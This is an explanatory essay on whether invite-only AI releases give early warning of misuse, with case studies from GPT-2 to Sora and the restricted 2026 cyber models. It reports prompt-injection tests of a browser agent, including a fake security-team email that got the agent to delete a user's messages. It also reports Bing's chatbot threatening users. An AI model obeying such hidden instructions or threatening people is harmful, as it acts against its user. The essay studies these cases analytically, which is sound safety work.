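# Can invite-only AI releases reveal misuse before wide release?

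## What is an invite-only AI release, and what would count as early warning?

In an invite-only release of an AI system, the developer or users it has already admitted decide who may use the system. In a wide release, anyone can use it, or at least any paying customer. Developers often move from one to the other in steps, adding users, larger models or new features, which is usually called a staged release. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, drew wide attention to the practice in 2019, when it published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. By 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic routinely restricted access to their strongest systems. For instance, all four models in Anthropic's Mythos line went only to organisations that the company had chosen or vetted, as the announcements in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show.

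Developers start with a small release partly in the hope of seeing misuse while they can still contain it. Misuse means people using a system to cause harm or to break its rules. A person who has a chatbot write a thousand fraudulent emails is misusing it, but a chatbot that gives an honest patient the wrong dose has a fault. The distinction matters because anyone using a system can run into a fault, while misuse requires a user who is inclined to it, and a developer that picks its first users has considerable influence over whether they include such a person.

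### Forms of limited access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release options into six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Writers on the subject still use this classification. A fully closed system stays inside the developer's organisation. The next level is gradual or staged access, followed by hosted access, where people use a website or app that the developer runs. API access lets customers' own software send requests to the model. With downloadable access, users receive the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and can run it themselves. A fully open release adds everything else, including the training data. More open releases let outsiders study a system more thoroughly but give the developer less control over what they do with it.

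Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as separate from a release's place on this scale. A developer can gate a hosted system, an API or a download. Gating works best where the developer runs the machines, because the developer can then revoke access. Downloads leak more easily. Solaiman notes that researchers share things within their own circles, and no company can fully monitor shared screens, lent passwords or copied weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still recommends limiting downloads of the riskier open models to credentialed researchers, as medical data collections such as UK Biobank do with their data.

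Even a waiting list that people join themselves involves selection, because someone has to decide who gets in first. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, it planned to admit direct invitees first, then heavy users of the older Sora and ChatGPT Pro subscribers, then subscribers to other paid plans, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Sora 2*.

In the same launch, each person admitted could invite four friends, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's Sora app is real but you'll need an invite*. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) explains that the company wanted people to "come in with your friends." If those friends could each invite four more, and everybody used every invitation, the developer would have picked one user in 21 after two rounds.

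Vetted partners are people or organisations that the developer selects for what they do. In February 2024 OpenAI gave the first Sora model to red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to artists and filmmakers for advice on making it more useful. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to large American technology firms for defensive work. Mosk (2026) counts twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and more than 40 other organisations that the company did not name, in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

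In June 2026, at the request of the Trump administration, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group first. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) puts the group at about 20 partners. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over who got access. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes customers whom the administration had to approve, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government." Either way, officials had a part in the decision, so older accounts of release don't quite fit. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) characterises Solaiman's gradient, and the related idea of structured access (keeping a model behind an interface so that the developer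 can monitor users and cut them off), as decisions that a developer makes about its own interface.

Trusted access is an ongoing arrangement in which a developer gives users whose identity and purpose it has checked stronger or less restricted capabilities than everyone else gets. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a tiered program for thousands of individual security workers and hundreds of teams, in which the top tier gets a model that refuses less. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, and Mythos 5.2 is for vetted security teams and life scientists. Such a tier may never widen into a public release, so its members' behavior is only indirect evidence of how the public would behave.

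### Why developers limit access

Finding misuse is one reason developers give for limiting a release. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), the company let only a small group of early testers upload footage of real people, and planned to watch that group for patterns of misuse and adjust its safety measures accordingly. With the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards held back misuse and whether legitimate customers could still get their work done. Twenty or so trusted partners can probably show quite well whether the safeguards interfere with legitimate work, but they are a poor source of evidence about misuse because they were admitted on the expectation that they wouldn't misuse the model.

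A different aim is to give defenders a head start, so that software makers can find and repair their flaws before attackers get a comparable tool. This aim does not depend on monitoring users. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the head start as a game in which the developer moves first and the others respond. For the step from an earlier Claude model to Mythos Preview, the best window of exclusive access for defenders is 24 rounds, or about 168 days, which lowers the frequency of attacks in the game from 0.34 to 0.27.

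Mosk found that firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it, and that the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so this is better evidence of defenders finding more flaws than of attackers achieving less. Anthropic also chose which firms got access, so the comparison was not randomized.

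A company may also restrict a release because it lacks computing capacity. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 preview, it said openly that a very fast version running on Cerebras hardware would go to select customers while it expanded capacity. In other cases the motive is less clear. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports a suspicion that Anthropic restricted Mythos because it could not serve the demand. Anthropic says its motive was purely safety.

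Restricting a release also attracts attention. Fortune (2026) says that fear of Mythos might be justified, but that fear is also effective marketing. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with the cynics, noting that Anthropic sold a guarded version of the model to the public two months after calling the original too dangerous to release. That timing does not settle much about Anthropic's motives, since a company that sincerely wanted time to build safeguards would have done the same.

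A single release can serve several of these aims, but they call for different groups of users. To give defenders a head start, the developer wants the most reliable ones it can find. To detect misuse, it needs at least some people who might behave badly. If chips are the constraint, it adds users when new machines arrive, whether or not anyone has finished studying the previous group. For publicity, it wants people who will show the system at its best. Limiting access also disadvantages those left out. While running the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI objected that this kind of government gating keeps the best tools from defenders who need them.

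### What an early warning requires

An early warning is a sign of harm that appears during limited access and that someone recognises in time to act before wide release. An invite-only release can produce one only if four conditions hold: misuse occurs among the invited users, someone notices it, it resembles what the wider public will later do, and the people in charge have the time and willingness to respond.

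Misuse may not occur among invited users. A developer that checks identities and purposes turns away the people most likely to cause harm, which makes the release safer but means the developer learns less about misuse. The remaining cases come from the occasional invited user who decides to misuse the system, stolen accounts, and users who test the rules out of curiosity.

The detection rate, the share of misuse that the developer or an outsider notices, depends on what they can see. In the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI ran automated checks called classifiers on the model's output as it appeared, and flagged activity could lead to a review of the whole account. Such reviews need records, but some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI says these customers' access to its more permissive cyber models may be limited.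 Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for Mythos models by default. Until a monitoring system that runs on the customer's own infrastructure is ready, it exempts eligible security customers who already had zero retention.

An invite-only release can have different users from the wide release. Twenty corporate partners will not show how teenagers use a video app. The product can also differ. A vetted user of Mythos 5.2 meets fewer blocks than a user of Fable 5.2, and so has less reason to look for a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. Yet Anthropic would want to know about jailbreaks before selling the guarded version to everybody.

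The time that matters is the lead time between the first sign of a harm in the small group and its appearance in the whole population. Solaiman found no standard length for a stage and estimated that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, intending to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. A company's willingness to act on a warning is harder to observe from outside. On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, OpenAI said that it hoped to make the models generally available within weeks. It would have had to weigh any bad result against that public plan, though this does not show that it would have ignored one.

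All four conditions must hold for the release to produce a warning, so a warning can be unlikely even when each condition is likely. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it did, the release would produce a warning about 24 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The 70 percent is invented, but the multiplication is a reason to be careful about treating a trial without warnings as evidence of safety. A trial could produce no warnings because the system is harmless, because nobody in the group was inclined to misuse it, or because nobody was looking for misuse.

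### The case that staging adds little

One sceptical argument is that a limited stage is often not worth much, even when it goes well. At the time of GPT-2, staged release meant publishing a weaker version and holding back the stronger one while looking for problems. For models that stay on the developer's servers, it now means little more than starting with limited access and fixing problems as they appear. If the new model is only slightly better than models already on sale, few problems will appear, because anyone who wanted to misuse it could have misused an existing one. A limited stage also mostly repeats earlier work if the developer has already drawn out the model's dangerous abilities in testing, left a margin for what the tests missed, hardened the model against jailbreaks and set up monitoring of requests.

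The argument holds only under demanding conditions. Even the sceptic grants that developers do not do all of that testing and monitoring very well, and that staging matters more once a smallish advance could enable a catastrophe. Published weights are a separate case, because a developer cannot take them back. The premise that advances are small is also less plausible now. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the most capable model that Anthropic then sold to the public scored 38.1. So for the restricted cyber models of 2026, the sceptic's case depends entirely on the quality of testing and monitoring.

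The sceptic's alternatives are fairly modest. A developer could at first withhold fine-tuning (further training by the customer) and powerful scaffolding (software around the model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). Or it could give fuller access to trusted users, or to so few untrusted ones that it can watch each of them closely. Access for a few untrusted users is the most relevant option for early warning, because it lets in people who might misuse the system and whom a vetted partnership tries to keep out.

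### Detector or selection

On one reading, an invite-only release is a way to detect misuse. With few users, the developer can monitor use closely, cut off anyone who causes harm, and fix some problems before they reach the public. OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment" and says it learns the most by carefully putting systems into the world. The invited users don't have to be representative of the public for this to be worthwhile, because one serious case can reveal a kind of misuse that nobody had thought to test for.

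On another reading, limited access mainly decides who shapes the use of a system first. Early users make the examples that others copy and settle what counts as normal. When invitations pass between friends, particular social circles get this role. In cybersecurity, the advantage of early access is partly commercial, as the title of Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) suggests. Mosk's data show that the choice of first users also changes what other people do. Independent researchers who sell the flaws they find, and who had no access to Mythos, shifted their work away from the firms given early access. Those who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Solaiman had already warned that decisions about restricting access contribute to a concentration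 of power, and that large developers cluster in Western countries while their systems are used worldwide.

Both readings could be true of the same release. If early users shape later use, misuse in the small group will tend to resemble misuse by the public, because the public partly learned it from them. The developer could not tell from that resemblance alone whether the early misuse had predicted the later misuse or started it. To find out, it would have to admit different kinds of people in different places and compare what followed.

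## What did invite-only AI releases reveal from GPT-2 to Sora?

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have not published a comparison of that kind for the limited releases they ran between 2019 and 2025. The available evidence is patchier, consisting of some counts from the companies, a few complaints from early users and, for the Sora app, a lot of journalism. The first groups ranged in size from four university teams with GPT-2 to the million people who downloaded the Sora app within days.

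### GPT-2: no misuse found in nine months

OpenAI limited which versions of GPT-2 it released more than who could use them. In February 2019 it published a small version for anyone to download, with 124 million parameters, the learned numbers whose count roughly tracks a model's capability. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters the same way in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Four university research groups, whose partnerships OpenAI announced in August, studied the full model before its public release.

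Researchers at Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists could do with GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Oregon looked for bias in the model. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had trained the model further on a particular subject.

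Their results mostly concerned what someone misusing GPT-2 could achieve. In one Cornell experiment, 72 percent of a group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83 percent for real New York Times articles, though a person had chosen the samples. The Middlebury team trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that they could produce propaganda for all four ideologies. When Cornell compared model sizes, readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one.

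Researchers invited to study the model, such as those at Cornell, were unlikely to run spam campaigns, so OpenAI had to look elsewhere for actual misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, says the company monitored online forums and found no direct misuse, but warns that skilled actors are hard to observe. By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases.

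This is fairly weak evidence that nobody misused GPT-2. OpenAI could not see what people did with a model after downloading it, and could not reliably recognise the model's output. Its detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. A spammer who didn't talk publicly about using the model could easily have escaped notice.

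In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million version, might change its plan to publish the full model. It is unclear whether stopping would have achieved much, because OpenAI had by then spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes an independent researcher who announced that he had replicated the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, argues that staged release depends on coordination between developers because others can replicate a withheld model.

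People still disagree about whether the caution made sense. The engineer Chip Huyen said in 2019 that the staged release wasn't particularly useful, because others could so easily repeat the work, but that it might set a precedent. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) says the feared harms never materialised, probably in part because alternatives had already appeared. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes GPT-2 as a case of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of rewriting its history. The dispute is about what it was reasonable to fear in February 2019, so the nine quiet months that followed can't settle it.

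### GPT-3: misuse that OpenAI had not expected

From June 2020, OpenAI gave developers and researchers access to GPT-3 through an API, starting with a private beta and a waiting list. It reviewed what customers planned to build and capped how much text they could generate.

This arrangement produced the best evidence that limited access can reveal misuse. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and similar risks that researchers had written about, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and using the model to act out racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of the misuse and had underestimated how common other kinds would be.

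OpenAI then changed several safeguards. It had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it expected propagandists to want long misleading articles. When it tried longer answers with a few customers, it found that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and it came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk. It also built classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, because the standard academic tests did not reflect the misuse it was seeing. OpenAI admits that it responded more slowly where it had no clear policy. It ended the waiting list only after it became more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

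OpenAI published this account in March 2022, shortly after opening the API to everyone in supported countries. It gave neither the number of early users nor a breakdown of cases by date, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate of misuse or tell how many of the surprises came during the private beta. OpenAI itself asked what kinds of incident it might still be missing.

The first users may also have been less carefully selected than the invitation list suggests. API customers are often companies that build apps for other people, and OpenAI notes that the "user" can be either the developer or the person using the developer's app. A vetted developer could therefore bring in people whom OpenAI had never vetted. This weakens OpenAI's control over access but probably helps it detect misuse, because the app's users are more like the general public.

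### DALL·E 2: a low count of violations

OpenAI published a usable count of violations for only one of these releases, its image generator DALL·E 2. The preview opened in April 2022 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). They could make 50 images a day, and the system refused prompts that broke its content rules and warned users that repeated attempts could get them suspended, as NPR (2022) found when it got access.

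By mid-May 2022, early users of DALL·E 2 had made more than three million images. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that OpenAI flagged less than 0.05 percent of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of those as violations and closed the accounts. If people had downloaded or shared all three million images, OpenAI would have flagged at most 1,500 and confirmed about 450 as violations. The true numbers were lower, since people surely discarded many images.

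The low count is weaker evidence of people's intentions than it may seem, because it leaves out requests that the filter refused and images that users made but never downloaded or shared. It reflects both how rarely trusted users tried to break the rules and how often the filter stopped them, and a developer planning a wide release would want to know these separately.

OpenAI had also asked the early users not to share realistic images that included faces. Jang thought this had been effective in limiting harm. It also meant that OpenAI could learn little from the preview about how images of realistic fake people would circulate, one of the main worries about image generators. OpenAI relaxed the rule in June, before the paid beta began, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*. That left some weeks to watch the effect on a group that was still fairly small.

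The preview was more clearly useful for finding faults. Early users flagged biased images, and OpenAI used their reports to develop and check a fix for prompts that don't specify race or gender, such as "firefighter". After the fix, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. Users who meant no harm could find this problem through ordinary use.

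From mid-May OpenAI added up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list, and in July it announced a beta that brought in more than a million. It dropped the list in September, when 1.5 million users were making over two million images a day. At that rate, they made as many images in about a day and a half as the early users had made in total by mid-May. OpenAI said it had improved its filters in the meantime to reject more sexual and violent requests, but its announcement did not include a new count of violations, so no one can check whether the violation rate stayed as low as it was in the preview.

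OpenAI credited its safety work for the wider release of DALL·E 2, but it also had competition by then. VentureBeat pointed out that Midjourney had opened its image generator to the public in July and Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion in August. People waiting for access to DALL·E 2 could use those instead, so a longer preview would have delayed its misuse without doing much to delay misuse of image generators in general.

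### Bing Chat: a report more than two months before launch

Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened people who were not trying to do anything wrong. This was a fault in the chatbot rather than misuse, but the case is still relevant because a warning sign apparently had no effect even though it came in time to act on.

On 23 November 2022, a user in India reported on Microsoft's public support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after the user told it that a humanoid robot named Sophia was better. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed." *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) places the exchange in a company test in India. It is unclear how many people took part.

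Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, at first to a limited set of users. Within days some of them were getting the same belligerent replies, and after the journalist Kevin Roose's long and disturbing conversation with the chatbot went viral, Microsoft and OpenAI hurried to reassure the public, according to Fortune (2023). The November post resurfaced only then, when the information designer Ben Schmidt found it, as The Decoder reported. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that it showed all the same misbehaviour. Microsoft responded to the February complaints by limiting how much people could chat, on the theory that the model behaved worse in long conversations.

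Microsoft told Futurism that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing more than a year before. So the November chatbot differed from the one it launched, and staff could have believed that the newer model had fixed the problem. Or perhaps nobody responsible for the launch read the post. Either way, a user accurately described the fault on the company's own public forum more than two months before the launch. A limited release needs somebody whose job is to read such reports and who can delay a launch because of them.

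### Claude for Chrome: results from the laboratory

In August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its Claude models read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a person's web browser. The first users were 1,000 subscribers to its expensive Max plan, taken from a waiting list.

The main danger was prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email so that the AI follows them instead of the user. Vetting users doesn't remove this danger, because the attackers are outside the invited group and can still send a trusted user a malicious email. But attackers have little reason to write attacks for an extension that 1,000 people use. Anthropic also sensibly asked for testers without sensitive or safety-critical setups, blocked financial sites and advised against using the extension for legal or medical matters, which left attackers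 with even less to steal.

The best-known figures from the pilot's announcement came from tests that Anthropic had run beforehand. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6 percent of the attacks succeeded, including an email that claimed to come from the employer's security team and got Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. With the safeguards, 11.2 percent succeeded, which Willison (2025) called "still a catastrophic failure rate." On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the rate fell from 35.7 percent to zero.

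Anthropic hoped the pilot would reveal real browsing habits and attack patterns its staff had not thought of, which its own tests could not provide. It is hard to tell how far this happened. When Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025, it again reported results from an internal attacker, a program that tried and combined known techniques. Better safeguards had cut the attacker's success rate against an older model, Sonnet 4, from 10.7 to 2.0 percent, and the rate against the new Opus 4.5 was 1.4 percent. Anthropic credited its training methods, improved classifiers and human red team. It did not describe any attack that pilot users had encountered.

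By the time the extension reached every paid plan in 2026, Anthropic was training its models against a growing library of attacks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* lists automated attackers, outside red-teamers and "real-world monitoring" as the library's sources. The monitoring presumably includes lessons from early users, though Anthropic does not say how many attacks came from each source.

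The same announcement shows that the results depended heavily on who was attacking. On a newer test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7 percent of the time. The two tests differ in several ways, so this rate isn't exactly comparable with the earlier 1.4 percent. Still, skilled attackers revealed a weakness that Anthropic's automated attacker had not. Anthropic's published results don't show that three months of use by 1,000 trusted users had revealed it either. On the newer test, attacks succeeded at most 0.3 percent of the time against the 2026 models with their full safeguards.

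### Sora: invited users, public harm

The Sora app was the largest and most public of these releases. It opened on 30 September 2025 in the United States and Canada, for iPhones only. It had a TikTok-like feed of short AI-generated videos. Users could record their face and voice and let other people put them into scenes, a feature first called cameos.

OpenAI presented the invitations partly as a safety measure. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) names fake videos of real people as a concern and lists "limited invitations" among the steps of a gradual release. OpenAI had tested the system with thousands of prompts from red-teaming. The share of unsafe videos that its safeguards blocked ranged from 95.1 percent for violence and gore to 99.7 percent for self-harm. The company had also given the app to its whole staff a week early, and reported that colleagues were making new friends that week.

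Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the launch that the company was sure to "discover new things we need to do" if the app did very well. MacRumors cites Bill Peebles, who led the project, as saying that Sora passed a million downloads in under five days, faster than ChatGPT had. People could install the app and wait for an invitation, so the number of actual users was probably smaller. But each new user got four invitations, so the group could grow quickly. If OpenAI had started with 1,000 people and everybody had used all their invitations, the fifth round alone would have admitted about a million.

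Misuse appeared on Sora within a day. *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley's hottest new social network* (2025), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes popular clips from the first 24 hours that included realistic police body-camera footage and fake security footage of a famous technology executive shoplifting. The YouTuber Justine Ezarik had let everyone use her likeness and asked people not to abuse it. Someone using the name "JustineLover" then posted a series of sexually suggestive clips of her. The account was gone before its videos reached her feed, which suggests that part of the moderation worked.

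Reporters also tested the app themselves. The Post got videos of real people dressed as Nazi generals. NPR's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025) describes generating a fake address by President Nixon about a faked moon landing, footage of a drone attack on a power plant, and short videos on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The weapons videos broke OpenAI's rules outright, though they contained too many errors to help anyone. Because NPR never shared them, they show what the safeguards let through but not what invited users were doing.

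OpenAI changed its copyright policy first. At launch, studios and other rights holders had to opt out to keep their characters off the app, and McKay's *OpenAI's New Video App Tops 1M Downloads* describes early clips of Marvel heroes fighting in surreal scenes. These users were not breaking OpenAI's rules. The company told NPR that it knew about the copyrighted material and felt it was giving people more freedom. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* reports that the film industry objected at once, and that three days after the launch Altman announced that characters would appear only if their rights holders opted in. By the eighth day, the filters were so strict that they refused Dracula and Winnie the Pooh, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*.

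Field (2025), in *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*, suggests that the reaction surprised the company. It is hard to see why, since studios had recently sued other makers of AI images and video, and in September Disney had sent a chatbot company a cease-and-desist letter over the use of Disney characters. A lawyer could have predicted most of the complaint before anyone used Sora.

OpenAI took longer to act on videos of dead public figures. Its safeguards blocked text requests for videos of public figures, but in practice the app let people depict historical ones. Users made clips of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a shop, fleeing the police and saying crude or racist things. King's daughter Bernice asked people to stop, and so did Zelda Williams, whose father, Robin Williams, was another frequent subject. On 16 October, after King's estate complained, OpenAI blocked videos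 of him and said that estates should have the final say over such likenesses. The app was still invite-only, as NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* notes, but the clips had already spread widely on other social media.

The high blocking rates in the system card did not predict this, because they measured how well OpenAI's safeguards caught videos that its policy prohibited. The first weeks exposed a gap in the policy. OpenAI permitted depictions of historical figures, citing strong free speech interests, so a filter that enforced the policy perfectly would still have let many of the King videos through.

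OpenAI then lifted Sora's invitation requirement in the United States, Canada and Japan for a "limited time," according to BGR's *You Can Use OpenAI's Sora 2 On Your iPhone Right Now*. But the Android version that arrived on 4 November started by invitation, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Brings Sora Video-Generating App to Android Devices* (2025) reported. OpenAI did not announce what result the invite-only stage had to reach before the app opened to everyone.

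Complaints continued after the changes. On 11 November the consumer group Public Citizen sent a letter demanding that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, calling the launch part of a "consistent and dangerous pattern" of rushed products (Fortune, 2025). Researchers at Ekō, a campaign group, set up teenage accounts and generated videos of school shootings, drug abuse and self-harm, although OpenAI had promised stricter limits for minors. Their examples show that the limits could fail, but not how often ordinary teenagers met such material, because Ekō wanted regulators to act and went looking for failures.

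OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing the app. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it cited focus and the growing demand for computing power. Safety may have played some part, but the timing is little evidence that OpenAI was acting on a warning. A day earlier, *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) had described how users could make videos from photos of family and friends if they confirmed that they had consent. OpenAI had restricted uploads of photos showing realistic people at launch, so it was still loosening its rules on likeness when it decided to close the app.

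### Early warning, or simply harm?

Sora's invite-only stage arguably gave early warning of misuse. The complaints about copyright and about King arrived while OpenAI still controlled admission, and it changed its rules before it dropped the invitations, so people who joined in November faced stricter rules than those who joined on the first day. If OpenAI had opened the app to everyone on 30 September, users would presumably have made more such videos before anyone stopped them.

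Sora's invitations limited who could make videos, but not who could see them. A clip of her father could harm Bernice King, and a fake police video could fool people on other platforms, whether or not they had invitations. For them, the wide release had in effect already happened. OpenAI put visible watermarks on downloaded videos, which may have reduced the deception, but a watermark does little to make a video less insulting. In the DALL·E 2 preview, OpenAI had dealt with this problem by asking early users not to share realistic faces, but Sora was a social network built for sharing.

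The people who raised the alarm were also mostly outsiders. The Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) says that OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures only after an outcry from families' estates and an actors' union. They could object because the videos had spread outside the trial. A more private trial would have spared them, but OpenAI's own staff would then have had to recognise the King clips as a problem, and its policy at the time allowed such clips. So it seems to me that the harm in Sora's first weeks also served as a warning about later harm.

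On the four conditions for an early warning, the six releases compare as follows.

| Release | Misuse among first users? | Did someone notice? | Similar to later public use? | Time and will to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | None found | Weak monitoring of public forums | Unclear | Yes, but others could copy the model |
| GPT-3 (from 2020) | Yes | Yes, OpenAI | Probably | Yes, though slow where it had no policy |
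| DALL·E 2 (2022) | Yes, rarely | Yes, OpenAI | Unclear, no later counts | Yes |
| Bing Chat (2022–23) | No, a fault | A user did; Microsoft unclear | Yes, closely | Time, but no visible action |
| Claude for Chrome (2025) | None published | Mostly internal tests | Unclear | Yes |
| Sora (2025) | Yes, within a day | Yes, mostly outsiders | Yes | Partly, after videos had spread |

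## What did the restricted releases of 2026 reveal, and did the restrictions hold?

The restricted models of 2026 raised a different concern for their developers than the Sora app did, because they could find flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and power grids depend on and write code to exploit them. From 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to the organisations in Project Glasswing, under terms that limited them to security work. Glasswing had about 50 partners by May, and Anthropic announced about 150 more in June.

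### Mythos Preview: fifty careful users

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, most of the partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws, and together they had found more than ten thousand. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them.

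Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the open-source projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The number of fixes was low partly because many reports were recent and some fixes go unannounced, but Anthropic still concluded that fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. It was useful to learn this from a small release, because attackers with a similar model would presumably find flaws faster than volunteers could repair them.

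Anthropic's update does not mention any partner misusing the model. Perhaps none did, or perhaps Anthropic preferred not to discuss its customers. Either way, the ten thousand flaws are evidence of what the model can do, not of how people will misuse it.

A developer can learn what a model can do from a few skilled people who want it to succeed. If one of them gets it to break into a well-defended system, the model has that capability, and it hardly matters who that person was. To learn about misuse, the developer needs to know which people will want to cause harm, what they will ask for, and how hard they will try to get past the safeguards. Those answers depend almost entirely on who the users are.

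Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Software owners and criminals look for flaws in much the same way, so Mozilla's engineers showed quite well what a criminal could find in Firefox with this model. They could not show how many criminals would try, or how those criminals would get hold of the model.

Anthropic monitored its partners, using classifiers to detect requests such as writing a computer worm, developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or looking for flaws, according to its *System Card* (2026). But it chose not to block any flagged requests, because it wanted trusted defenders to work freely. In models for the general public, it planned to block worms and most exploit development.

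The Glasswing partners could not test the safeguards that the public would later meet, because a partner who wanted an exploit could just ask for one. The classifier's alarms could still have shown Anthropic how often legitimate security work looks suspicious. But that rate would have been an imperfect guide to a public release, where most people whom a classifier wrongly blocks are doing ordinary programming.

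The terms of access also ruled out evidence about other kinds of misuse, because the partners were companies checking their own software. In April 2026, while the first partners were scanning their code, a Chinese app studio was using one of Anthropic's widely available models to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

That case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was one of illicit distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's answers without permission. Anthropic published only its most notable cases, so this is not a full count. The pattern fits the view that restriction kept misuse down, but it also means that Anthropic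 learned about nearly all of these schemes from models that anyone could buy.

### Fable 5: a bypass within days of launch

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that it now considered strong enough. It had been developing them for months and had doubled the staff working on them. But because its assessment changed within a week, the company had little time to try the safeguards with real users.

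Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Glasswing partners could move to Mythos 5, a less restricted form of the same model.

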